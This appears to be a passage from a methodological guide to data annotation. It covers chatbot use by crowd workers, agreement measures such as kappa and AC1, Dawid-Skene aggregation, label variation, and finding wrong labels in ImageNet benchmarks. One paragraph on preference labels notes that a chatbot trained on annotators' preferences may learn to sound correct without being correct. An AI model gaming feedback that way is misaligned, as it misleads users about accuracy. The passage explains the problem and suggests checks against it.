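People hired to label data may use a language model to produce their answers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text, that 33–46% of the workers had used one. The study was small, and a chatbot saves more effort on a summary than on a yes-or-no label. In a later experiment by the same group, asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved the estimated use. Signs that workers have used a model include pasted text, unusually uniform wording and labels that repeat a particular model's mistakes.

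Many projects show annotators a model's answer and ask them to correct it. This can help when the right answer is easy to check, but on subjective tasks people tend to accept the model's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models also scored higher when evaluated against these labels.

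A test set with pre-filled labels may therefore overstate the accuracy of the model that filled them in. To check for this, a team can hide the suggestions for a random tenth of the examples and compare the labels made with and without them. It can also have annotators answer before they see the model's suggestion, though this loses most of the time that pre-filling saves.

### Choosing between two chatbot answers

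Chatbot developers rely on preference labels, which record an annotator's choice among two or more answers to the same request. They typically train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. Annotators' tastes can therefore influence every answer the chatbot gives.

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report that the company hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Selecting people this way makes the labels more consistent, but some of that consistency reflects the researchers' preferences, much as the labels in Sofia reflected the client's.

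A single preference also mixes several qualities. An annotator may choose an answer because it is correct, polite, well laid out or just long. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers with a more assertive tone. If the instructions don't say whether accuracy outweighs style, or if the pay is too low for annotators to spend time looking things up, a chatbot trained on their preferences may learn to sound correct without being correct. Developers can check for this by including pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong. They can also ask for separate ratings of accuracy and style.

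Models now do much of this comparing too. Their choice can depend on which answer comes first, so each pair should be judged in both orders.

### What to record about annotators

For a long time, most papers reported little about their labellers. In the 2019 study of papers that classified Twitter posts, about three-quarters of those with new human labels gave some information about who had applied them, and none reported how much crowd workers had earned. The 2021 study took a random sample of papers from 2013 to 2018 across many disciplines. Of the 45 with new human labels, 42% did not report who had applied them, 69% did not mention pay and 84% did not mention training. With only 45 papers, the true share that did not report who had applied the labels could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 57%.

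The newer audit covers only NLP and counts annotation tasks, not papers, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the older ones. It does allow a comparison over time within NLP:

| Share of annotation tasks for which the paper reports | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether they were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
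| Annotators' language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Any training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators' ages | 0.8% | 7.3% |

A step that a paper doesn't report may still have happened. The audit counts annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that figure includes every task that needed no expertise.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 dataset of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. Its makers hired 14 people through a freelancing site, tested and trained them, and had three people label each of 15,000 comments. They also reported the annotators' nationalities, languages, genders and age ranges, so anyone reusing the data for another country can judge whether those annotators would have understood the comments there.

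A dataset maker should record how it found, tested, trained and paid the annotators, how many there were and how many labelled each example. It should also keep the exact instructions and examples they received, a screenshot of what they saw, and whether they had to apply a rule or give their own opinion. Miceli and colleagues would add whose product the labels serve, who chose the categories and who settled disputes. If a model applied the labels, the dataset maker should record the same details as for a model that generates data, plus what context the model saw and how people checked its answers. If annotators saw a model's suggestions, the dataset maker should record the suggestion alongside each label.

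Personal details about annotators need more care. An annotator's age or politics may matter when labelling abuse but not when labelling car parts, and in a team of 14, a few such facts can identify someone. Dataset makers should collect only what helps others interpret the labels, let annotators decline to answer, and publish totals for the group instead of individual profiles.

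## Measuring agreement and handling disagreement

Once several people have labelled the same comments, the forum company can count how often they agree. Interpreting that count is harder, and the company still has to decide what to do with comments that received different labels.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments as abusive or acceptable. They agree that 5 are abusive and 85 are acceptable. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator labels 5 of those abusive. Raw agreement is the share of comments to which both give the same label, which is 0.90 in this case.

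Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read anything. Each used "abusive" for 10 comments in 100. Two people who assigned labels at random at those rates would both choose "abusive" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "acceptable" 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of comments. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

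*A* is the raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two annotators and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to:

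α = 1 − (*n* − 1)*d* / (*n*₀*n*₁)

Here *n* is the number of labels (200), *d* is the number of comments on which the annotators disagreed (10), and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of "acceptable" and "abusive" labels (180 and 20). Alpha is 0.45. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels pooled together, while kappa uses each annotator's own rates. In their survey of these measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) report that the difference is usually small. They prefer pooling when the question is whether other annotators would reproduce the labels.

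Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people grade 12 items from 1 to 5, with some grades missing. Alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.85 if larger gaps between grades count for more.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on kappa's behaviour with lopsided data, gives the formula for *K* categories:

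*E* = Σ π(1 − π) / (*K* − 1)

The sum runs over the categories, and π is the average share of labels that a category receives. In the example, *E* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88.

The second column of figures below keeps the same 10 splits but makes abuse as common as acceptable comments.

| | Abuse rare | Abuse common |
|---|---|---|
| Both abusive, both acceptable, split | 5, 85, 10 | 45, 45, 10 |
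| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

### Why the coefficients diverge on rare categories

As one category becomes rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. AC1's estimate falls towards 0. Artstein and Poesio show that when a category is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's rare-category items that the other annotator also puts in that category. In the example, the first annotator called 10 comments abusive, and the second agreed about 5 of them. A kappa of 0.44 is therefore a fair description of how well they agree about abuse, while 0.90 describes how well they agree about comments in general.

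Gwet regards kappa's behaviour as a flaw because he thinks chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88–100% of their judgements about one personality disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1.00. The paper describes AC1's closeness to raw agreement as an advantage.

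That closeness can mislead, however. Suppose both annotators pick 10 comments at random and call them abusive without reading any. They will typically agree on 82 of the 100. Kappa is then 0, but AC1 is 0.78, which looks respectable even though the labels contain no information. Kappa or alpha is therefore the better guide to whether the forum company's annotators can recognise abuse. It is safest to publish the counts, so that readers can work out all four measures.

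Kappa and AC1 also diverge in real data, though by less. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), native speakers labelled YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not, with three annotators for each dialect. For the Moroccan comments, 49% of which were sexist by majority vote, a version of kappa for several annotators was 0.533 and AC1 was 0.537. For the Egyptian comments, 35% of which were sexist by majority vote, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.640.

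### What a good score does and doesn't establish

Researchers have not settled on a minimum acceptable level of agreement, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice "little more than a black art". Many researchers who label text follow a convention from Krippendorff, under which 0.8 is good and 0.67 allows tentative conclusions, although Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". In medicine, the popular Landis and Koch scale would rate the forum's 0.44 as "moderate". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that this scale does not fit AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

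To measure agreement, Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators who work alone from written instructions fixed in advance. The team that relabelled ImageNet instead revised its definitions along the way and settled doubtful cases in a group chat. This may well have improved the labels, but agreement reached by discussion is no evidence that another team would reach the same answers. A team that wants both the improved labels and that evidence can calculate agreement from everyone's first answers and hold the discussion afterwards.

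Even independent annotators can agree on a wrong answer. If three non-gardeners all read "deadhead the lot of them" as a threat, their agreement raises every coefficient. A low coefficient also doesn't prove that most labels are wrong. The forum's two annotators have a kappa of only 0.44, but if they are right about all 90 comments on which they agree, they average 95 correct labels each out of 100.

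An agreement coefficient is also a poor predictor of whether a model can learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models tolerated a lot of random disagreement but performed worse with a little disagreement that followed a pattern.

### Turning several labels into one

Majority vote works well when most annotators are right and make their mistakes independently. If each of three annotators has an 80% chance of labelling a comment correctly, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a comment is so misleading that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further. Majority vote also gives every annotator equal weight, so two novices can outvote an expert.

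In expert adjudication, someone with more knowledge or authority decides the disputed cases. This is practical when disputes are few, as in the forum example, where the expert would read 10 comments instead of 100. But the expert never sees the other 90, so mistakes the annotators agreed on remain. It helps to give the expert a random sample of undisputed comments as well, and to hide the earlier votes until the expert has answered. The expert's habits also affect the labels, which matters most for judgements that experts disagree about.

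A statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 weighs annotators by how reliable they seem to be, without needing any known answers. It assumes that each comment has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a fixed rate of each kind of mistake. The calculation alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the mistakes:

1. Give each comment a provisional probability of being abusive, such as its share of "abusive" votes.
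2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate how common abuse is. For each annotator, also estimate how often they flag abusive comments and how often they flag acceptable ones.
3. Treat the estimated rates as correct and recalculate each comment's probability. For each possible true label, multiply how common that label is by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
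4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has settled on 10% of comments being abusive and on these rates for three annotators:

| Annotator | Flags abusive comments | Flags acceptable comments | Vote on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | Acceptable |
| B | 60% | 20% | Abusive |
| C | 60% | 20% | Abusive |

If the comment is abusive, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0036. If it is acceptable, the product is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0353. The probability of abuse is therefore 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0353), or about 9%, even though two of the three annotators labelled the comment abusive. If all three votes were reversed, the probability would be 56%, so A's vote would outweigh the other two.

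Each round of the calculation makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, under the formula that Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, give for this family of models:

Σᵢ log Σ_z *p*(*z*) Πⱼ *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*, *a*ⱼ)

For each comment *i* and possible true label *z*, the method multiplies the probabilities of the votes *y* from each annotator *j*, given that annotator's error rates *a*. It then sums over the possible labels and looks for the error rates that best fit all the comments.

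Later versions also estimate how hard each item is, or include a classifier's predictions as an extra annotator. If B and C have both misunderstood a guideline, they will keep agreeing with each other, and the basic method may wrongly rate A as the unreliable one. The estimates are also uncertain for anyone who has labelled only a few comments.

A soft label avoids choosing a winner. If two of three annotators call a comment abusive, its label is two-thirds abusive. In training, the usual penalty for a model that predicts a probability *q* when the vote share is *s* is:

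−[*s* log *q* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)]

The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *s*, so the model learns to predict the split among annotators. If the majority label were used instead, *s* would be 1, and the penalty would push the model towards certainty.

However, three votes give only a rough estimate of the split. A comment that divides readers in half will get three identical votes one time in four. A careless click also counts as much as a considered judgement. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three people label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and one of them gave an emotion to only 184. The researchers concluded that this annotator was not engaging with the task, partly because they had left equally sparse answers in other projects. The researchers treated the blanks as missing data, not as votes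 for "no emotion".

### Noise or variation

The Dawid-Skene method and, in effect, majority vote treat every disagreement as noise around a true answer. Annotations certainly contain some noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Other researchers hold that some disagreement reflects several defensible readings, and that datasets should keep this label variation. Aroyo and Welty (2015) questioned whether there is one true answer to find. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement to three sources: a vaguely defined task, an ambiguous input and the annotator's own attitude. Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" can imply that somebody must be wrong. Cabitza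 and colleagues (2023) set out "perspectivism", the view that dataset makers should preserve differing opinions, and not only in the most subjective tasks. In its weak form, people collect several perspectives during labelling but may still train a model to give one answer. In its strong form, the model's output should also reflect the range of views.

Part of the case is about fairness. If a fifth of the forum's annotators consistently see an insult that the rest miss, a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators will usually discard their view on any comment of that kind. The Dawid-Skene method would also record them as inaccurate.

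The empirical case relies heavily on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who studied natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that SNLI was built for. If disagreement came only from random mistakes, one answer should clearly lead as more people respond. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that disagreement in this study persisted as more ratings came in. This is good evidence that not all disagreement is random, but it doesn't prove that both answers are defensible, since a trick arithmetic question can divide people however many respond, even though one of their answers is wrong.

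### Separating error from variation

Asking annotators the same question twice can test whether their disagreements are just random slips. If everyone responds to a given comment with the same probabilities, and only chance decides each answer, then two people should disagree as often as one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If two people disagree more often than that, there must be stable differences between them.

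Bazaid and Zubiaga's data allow this comparison. Their annotators changed their own labels on 6.6% of 96 repeated comments. Across all 6,731 comments, the three votes split on 34.1%, so any two annotators disagreed about 22.7% of the time. Slips would explain less than a third of that. The estimate is rough, because the sample of repeated comments is small and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers, but the gap is wide. By the same reasoning, much of the disagreement in Abercrombie and colleagues' study could be noise, since annotators there contradicted themselves 25% of the time.

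A stable difference may still be a mistake, for instance if an annotator consistently applies a misreading of the guidelines. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators averaged 98.3% on hidden items with known answers, which makes gross misunderstanding unlikely, though those items were clear cases. To distinguish a mistake from a view, someone has to find out why the annotator chose the label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) proposed an extra round in which annotators explain their labels, so that a label without a valid reason can count as an error. This takes more work than collecting votes, and whoever judges the reasons can also be wrong.

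In some tasks, annotators seem to disagree mainly because the cases are difficult, not because their opinions differ. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied labels for how one sentence relates to the next when no word such as "because" makes the relation explicit. Ten crowdworkers labelled each pair of sentences, choosing among 29 relations, and on average they chose 6.3 different relations per pair. The researchers link much of this variation to inconsistent answers on cases that are hard to think through. In such cases, keeping each person's label as a "perspective" may record little more than confusion.

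### Models that predict individual annotators

If annotators differ in stable ways, researchers can try to train a model to predict each person's labels. Some models have a shared component that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. Others represent each annotator as a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training and combines with the text. This second approach works better when there are thousands of annotators with few labels each.

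Yung and colleagues tested both designs. With the relations grouped into five broad classes, the second design predicted an individual worker's label correctly 84% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary model that gave the same answer for everyone. With 17 classes, the figures were 44% and 28%, and a model trained directly on the vote shares came closer to the overall distribution of labels. The design with separate outputs did badly with both 5 and 17 classes. Modelling individuals therefore seems to require either few categories or many labels per person.

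Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on their sexism labels in three ways: with majority labels, with soft labels, and with one output per annotator. All three predicted the majority label about equally well. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes shrank slightly, from 25.4 percentage points with majority labels to 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with individual outputs. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. None of the models could reliably identify which comments people would disagree about. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model ranked them correctly 67% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a simple model based on word counts.

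The study also found that models trained on majority labels, along with the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. The models' error rates on contested comments are less bad than they look, because the annotators' own error rate on those comments is 33%. When three annotators split two to one, the one in the minority counts as wrong by majority vote.

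So far, individual models are worst at representing the people they are meant to help, those whom a majority vote ignores. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured error on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement with others exceeded the usual level in that dataset. If labels ran from 0 to 100, that would add 250 to the average squared error. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. Similarly, with 17 classes, Yung and colleagues' better design was 25% accurate for workers with low kappa scores and 44% accurate for those with high ones.

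The study cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for this finding. Models may neglect unusual views, perhaps because they learn mostly from people who share the common one. Or some annotators who disagree with the others may be clicking at random, which no model can predict. Comparing annotators who are equally consistent with themselves would help to settle this. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is sensible when disagreement comes from confusion, but if the dataset is meant to capture how opinions differ, such guidelines would improve the score by removing those differences.

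### Choosing what to do with a disagreement

The right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Khurana and colleagues distinguish inputs that lack information from inputs that people understand the same way but judge differently. Factual tasks and unclear definitions add two more cases, and all four are shown here with examples from the forum.

| Reason for disagreement | Example | Typical sign | What to do |
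|---|---|---|---|
| Factual task | Does the comment contain a phone number? | People change their answer when shown the evidence | Adjudicate, vote or use Dawid-Skene, and keep one label |
| Ambiguous item | "You'll pay for that hedge" | More context settles it | Show the thread and relabel, or keep a soft label if the context is lost |
| Unclear definition | Does quoting an insult count as abuse? | Disputes cluster on one kind of comment | Rewrite the definition and relabel the comments it affects |
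| Value judgement | Is condescension abusive? | People give reasons and stick to their answers | Keep the individual votes, and say who chose any single label and how |

When annotators disagree, the definition is the first thing to check, because one unclear sentence can cause hundreds of disputes, and no method of combining votes will fix it. Agreement should therefore be calculated separately for each category or field, to reveal unclear definitions. In CroissantMiner, a project on dataset descriptions, agreement on the field "publisher" was below chance (AC1 = −0.09), which suggests that people had different ideas of what a publisher is.

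Value judgements are the hardest case, because the forum must still remove a comment or leave it up. The company can choose a rule, such as "condescension is allowed", and ask annotators to apply it whatever they think. Labelling is then a kind of factual task, and a dissenting label is a mistake about the rule. If the company wants to know how the forum's members would react, it should ask for their opinions and keep all of them. If it mixes the two approaches, nobody can tell whether a dissenting annotator misapplied the rule or objected to it.

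The choice between scoring against a majority label and scoring against the full distribution of votes can also change how a benchmark ranks systems. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which the organisers scored systems against both the majority label and the distribution of six annotators' votes. The team that came first by majority label ranked between 14th and 16th on the distribution. A dataset maker who publishes the separate votes allows both kinds of scoring, since users can calculate the majority label themselves. Publishing only the majority label rules out scoring against the distribution, because users can't recover the votes from it.

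## Finding wrong labels in image test sets

Separate votes show where annotators disagreed, but most image test sets have only one label per image. Somebody has to look at the images again to find out how many of those labels are wrong, or which ones. Volkov and colleagues did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Most auditors can check only some, and the way they choose those images limits what they can conclude.

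### Estimating the error rate

The simplest audit is to relabel a random sample. If 44 of 400 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 14%. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side of the estimate requires a sample of about 940 images. The sample doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

Images can have different chances of selection, as long as each has some chance and the auditor knows what it is. If reviewers check every suspicious image and a random tenth of the rest, each error they find among the rest counts as ten. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used such weighting on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Their method predicts which records are likely to contain errors and selects those for review more often. It typically needed 603 reviews to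 estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,154 for a cautious standard formula applied to a plain random sample.

### Flagging labels that a model rejects

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out, uses a trained model to find individual errors:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the rest, then rotate the parts until every image has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. Each prediction gives a probability for every class.
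2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives it on images with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and treat the most probable of these as the likely true class. Leave the image out of the count if there are none.
4. Count the images by given label and likely true class, and scale the counts to match the number of images with each label. The cases where the two differ give the estimated number of errors.
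5. Rank all the images by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the lowest-ranked images, up to the estimated number of errors.

Each class has its own threshold because models are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. An image labelled "fox" counts as a likely dog if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.85. If the model gives "dog" 0.7 and "fox" 0.25, the image counts as neither. If 760 of 1,000 images labelled "fox" count as foxes, 40 as dogs and 200 as neither, scaling the first two counts to total 1,000 gives an estimate of 50 errors.

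The method assumes that each image has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, annotators may often confuse leopards with jaguars, but they are as likely to mislabel a leopard in plain view as one half hidden in grass. The method misses errors the model has learned to repeat, as the classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP did. It also flags some correct labels on unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the flagged errors did not match those people recognised.

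The best-known use of the method is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which applied it to ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Error rates across the datasets averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. ImageNet's rate was 5.8%.

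These are lower bounds, because the crowdworkers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a random unflagged image from each class and found that 16% of those labels were wrong. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, their errors add about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate, for a total of about 20%. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, so the method was a good way to choose which images to check first. But the crowdworkers confirmed less than a third of the estimated errors.

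The 20% also depends on what counts as an error. The experts counted images where the given label was right but another label was too. Without those images, the error rate calculated from their figures is about 9%, not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they accepted any label whose object was in the picture.

### Using models as judges

A model that accepts both images and text can check whether a label fits an image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study from Meta, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol an image and a short list of defined classes. It counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it.

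On ImageNet images that classifiers tend to fail, 86% of the labels that the judges rejected were wrong, and the judges caught 68% of the wrong labels. On random ImageNet images, those figures fell to 68% and 47%. An auditor who knows the judges' error rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here *q* is the share of all labels that the judges reject, *a* the share of wrong labels they reject, and *b* the share of right labels they reject. In one of Guo's samples *q* was 30.5%, *a* was 65% and *b* was about 8%, which implies that about 39% of the labels were wrong.

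The correction works only if people have measured *a* and *b* on images of the same kind. On ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs, the judges caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found. Rates measured on ordinary ImageNet images would have given an estimate of 0–3% wrong labels, while the annotator found 10%.

Auditors also need to check labels that the models accept. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data, reports 92.6% accuracy if every label the models agreed on counts as correct. After experts checked a sample of those labels, the estimate fell to 90.5%. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of the questions that nearly all models answered against the label, and a control sample of other questions. It estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, a benchmark about which objects appear in a picture, has a wrong or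 ambiguous label.

### How failure screens collect wrong labels

When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. A failure screen, which keeps only those examples, is meant to select difficult images, but it also keeps mislabelled images that models classify correctly.

Guo measured how much this matters by applying hundreds of screens to ImageNet's validation images, taking the correct labels from ReImageNet, a relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. Guo left out the 2% of images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, and 11.1% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo then ran 66 supervised classifiers (models trained on ImageNet's own labels). All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those images had a wrong label.

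A short calculation shows how a screen changes the error rate. Suppose a test set has *N* images and a share π of them have wrong labels. If a share *c* of the wrongly labelled images survives the screen, π*cN* wrong labels are left. If a share *f* of all images survives, *fN* images are left. The share of survivors with a wrong label is therefore:

θ = π*c* / *f*

For the screen with 66 classifiers, π is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so *c* is about 21%. The screen excluded nearly four-fifths of the wrong labels, but it excluded more than 98% of the correctly labelled images. The last two columns of the table below apply the same calculation to three of Guo's screens.

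| Models that must all fail | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (ResNet-50, a standard classifier) | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
| Four | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

The screen drops an image as soon as any model's answer matches its label, so each extra model is another chance for an image to be dropped. A model matches a correct label by recognising the object, but it matches a wrong label only by giving the same wrong answer, which happens less often. Stricter screens therefore lose correctly labelled images faster, and the share of wrong labels among the remaining images rises. Guo calls this error enrichment. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the error rate rose by a factor of 1.34 when Guo added models and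 1.49 when Guo had one model try more views of each image.

Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could be marked wrong for naming a different one. Only 11% were what a benchmark maker wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised.

A strict failure screen works much like confident learning, except that the benchmark maker keeps the suspicious images instead of correcting their labels. Guo ranked images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label and took as many from the bottom as the screen had selected. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also in the screen's selection.

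The exact percentages depend on the relabelling. Under ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models proposed, the error rate was 15.7% for all images and 69% for the survivors. For 14% of images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right, but under both, the error rate is higher for the survivors than for all images.

Guo also fitted a curve that uses the share of images surviving a screen to predict what share of the survivors have wrong labels. Its predictions for two other families of models were within 2.4 percentage points on average, but those models were tested on the same ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels, but human relabelling found 67%. A benchmark maker can use the curve as a warning, but should relabel a random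 sample of the survivors to get the actual rate.

### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) presents a benchmark of images from ImageNet and several related test sets. The researchers kept only images that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, got wrong in all 324 differently zoomed and positioned crops. They knew that some labels would be wrong, so one of them looked through the images and flagged 3,133 as ambiguous. Groups of students reviewed these, and the researchers then removed 2,280. They estimated that 14.7% of the labels in the final set of 10,980 images were still wrong.

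Guo matched about half of the benchmark to the original ImageNet images and looked up their ReImageNet labels. Of the 5,464 images with a settled label, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. For images from the other sources, a single annotator who saw no model output found that 41% of the labels were wrong, but could decide only 143 of 200 cases. Weighted by source, these figures give an error rate of about 36% for the whole benchmark.

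The cleaning probably helped. When Guo reran the screen without it, more than half of the validation images that remained had wrong labels. But the students saw only what one person had flagged, so any wrong label that looked plausible to that person stayed in.

ImageNet-A is an exception. Its makers collected photographs from the web that ResNet-50 models misclassified, and people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo's annotator was able to judge 140 images and found wrong labels on 10% of them (95% confidence interval 5–16%), about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. Another 60 images were unclear, so the true rate could be considerably higher. Volkov and colleagues estimated a rate of at least 5.8%, based on images where two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label.

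Part of the explanation is that ImageNet-A's screen limited models' predictions to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fewer images pass this screen because models can't confuse them with the other 800 classes, but it removes correctly and incorrectly labelled images at similar rates. In the formula, *c* and *f* therefore shrink together and θ hardly changes. When Guo applied a version of this screen to ImageNet's validation images, 2.3% passed with 200 classes and 6.9% with all 1,000, but the error rates were similar, at 24% and 28%.

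The smaller choice of classes can't fully explain this, however, because 24% is still well above the 6.5% of labels that are wrong in those classes overall. The human selection after the screen, which Guo did not repeat, probably accounts for much of the difference.

Checking every image that passes the screen can also work, but it discards many of them. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. These images were still hard for models that had played no part in the screen, which averaged 44% on them, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

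### Whether wrong labels change the ranking

A researcher who only wants to know which model is best might not mind wrong labels if they lower every model's score equally, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested models on ImageNet-V2, their rebuilt version of ImageNet's test data. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. The ranking of 34 models also stayed largely the same when Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the errors they had found in ImageNet.

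Recht and colleagues' result is strong evidence that researchers had not merely tuned their models to the old test images. It is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because the new set repeats the old labelling procedure and has a similar error rate, 11.9% by the relabelling that Guo used. Two test sets can rank models the same way because they share faults. *SALUS* (2026) raises this possibility about benchmarks for writing database queries.

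A model's measured accuracy has two parts:

measured accuracy = (1 − π)*a* + π*r*

In this formula, *a* is the model's accuracy on correctly labelled images and *r* is how often it matches the wrong labels. If every model has the same *r*, the ranking is right however many labels are wrong. If *r* differs, a less accurate model can rank higher by matching more of the wrong labels. To make up for each point it trails by on *a*, it needs a lead of (1 − π)/π points on *r*, which is 8 points when 11.1% of the labels are wrong, about 2 at 32% and only 0.6 at 61%. Rankings on heavily screened benchmarks are therefore easier to reverse.

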